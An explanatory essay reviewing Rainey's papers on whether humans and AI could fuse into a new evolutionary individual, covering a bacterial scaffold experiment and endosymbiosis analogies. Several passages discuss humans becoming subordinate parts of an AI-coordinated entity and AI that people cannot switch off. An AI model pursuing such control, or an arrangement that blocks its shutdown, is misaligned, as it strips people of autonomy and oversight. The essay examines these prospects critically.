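*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes a simple way to achieve this. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and require parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Children would then inherit both their parents' genes and an AI shaped by their parents. Rainey suggests that inheriting the AI from one parent, as with mitochondria, would work best because inheriting it from both could cause conflict.

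The paper supports the idea with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that did not need each other. Researchers grew mixtures of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of these communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing strain took over every community within 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains persisted.

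Selection among communities therefore overcame selection within them, even though the researchers imposed community reproduction from outside. Rainey calls such an arrangement a scaffold. He expects partners to eventually evolve ways of staying together without it, although this experiment didn't show that.

In 2025, Rainey and Hochberg considered an AI that doesn't reproduce. The opening of their article, reprinted in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), imagines a system spread throughout society that advises people and learns from them. According to the Max Planck Institute's summary, people would provide reproduction and energy, and the AI would be the informational hub. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) says humans could become "subcomponents of an AI-coordinated entity".

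Rainey's 2026 paper explains why humans might end up subordinate to AI. In every known transition in which separate organisms combined into a new individual, the parts lost autonomy. When the first complex cell formed, one partner gave rise to the nucleus, which came to control the partner that became the mitochondrion. Selection on a combined individual made of humans and AI would not depend on which had created the other. If AI were better placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information, humans could become like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

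The complex cell is weak evidence about which partner would take control. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* reports that earlier studies found genes from the archaeal partner, which gave rise to the nucleus, mainly in systems that copy and read genetic information. That would fit Rainey's view that the partner that handles information takes control. But the paper attributes the dominant contribution to the complex cell's origin to archaea, so their role may have gone well beyond handling information. The archaeal partner was probably also the host, and the younger organelles, the chromatophore and the nitroplast, came under their hosts' control too. Control may therefore go to the partner that contains the other, but it isn't clear which partner that would be in a union of humans and AI.

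Rainey's conditions for such a union are also demanding. He concludes that AI that doesn't reproduce could change how selection acts on people, but would not by itself create a combined individual. That would require either AI lineages that reproduce and stay attached to people, or AI that children reliably inherit. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that his paper doesn't predict such a transition. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* says it is still unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could evolve in this way.

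Time is another obstacle. Thirty-five human generations, the number of rounds in the bacteria experiment, would take about 900 years. Rainey accepts that devices and operating systems would change quickly. He requires only that children receive what their parents' software has learned about responding to people, but that learning would still have to remain usable for generations.

Businesses could reproduce much faster than people, because copying one doesn't require anyone to have children. People could then become subordinate to AI at work, following routines it sets, without any change in human biology. So Rainey's business scenario is a more immediate concern than inherited devices, though both are speculative.

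Rainey argues that AI differs from tools such as hammers, which people have inherited and improved without merging with them, because AI learns from its user and responds immediately, so people could come to depend on it much faster. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a combined evolutionary individual would not necessarily have a single mind. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a lasting set of memories and goals with it, and says that nobody has established the highest level.

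Rainey and Hochberg describe the prospect differently. Hochberg says it would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable organisation. Rainey thinks the result would probably horrify people today. He also worries that religious groups or political parties could require their followers to use AI systems trained to support the group's goals. Even if the whole is stable, it can still be bad for the people who are its parts.

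### Does only endosymbiosis last?

Biology does not support the claim that the only lasting relationships between very different living things are endosymbiotic. Some writers on AI draw this stronger conclusion from mitochondria and argue that humans and AI should therefore become parts of one system in which neither can survive alone.

Partners can form a lasting unit without one living inside the other. *Host-initiated microbial association leads to stable ectosymbiosis in an ecological model* describes partnerships in which one microbe lives attached to the outside of another. Selection can act on such a pair if the partners pass to the next generation together more often than they would by chance. Bobtail squid and their glowing bacteria don't even stay together from one generation to the next, because young squid pick up their bacteria from the sea.

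Fisher and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between hosts' dependence on bacteria inside their cells and on bacteria outside them, though the results were close to significant. Among the 54 partnerships whose age they could estimate, hosts in older ones were no more dependent than hosts in younger ones.

Endosymbiosis doesn't guarantee mutual dependence either. *Variation and asymmetry in host-symbiont dependence in a microbial symbiosis* (Minter, Lowe and colleagues, 2018) tested different pairings of *Paramecium* and *Chlorella* and found that some partners needed each other while others could live apart. An endosymbiont can also degenerate even when its host needs it, as *Hodgkinia* has.

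A relationship can also last without being good for both sides. The ancient spore-killing *wtf* genes of yeast are one example.

Deliberately making people and AI unable to survive apart would also weaken the controls people already have, because people could no longer switch off even a badly behaved AI without endangering themselves.
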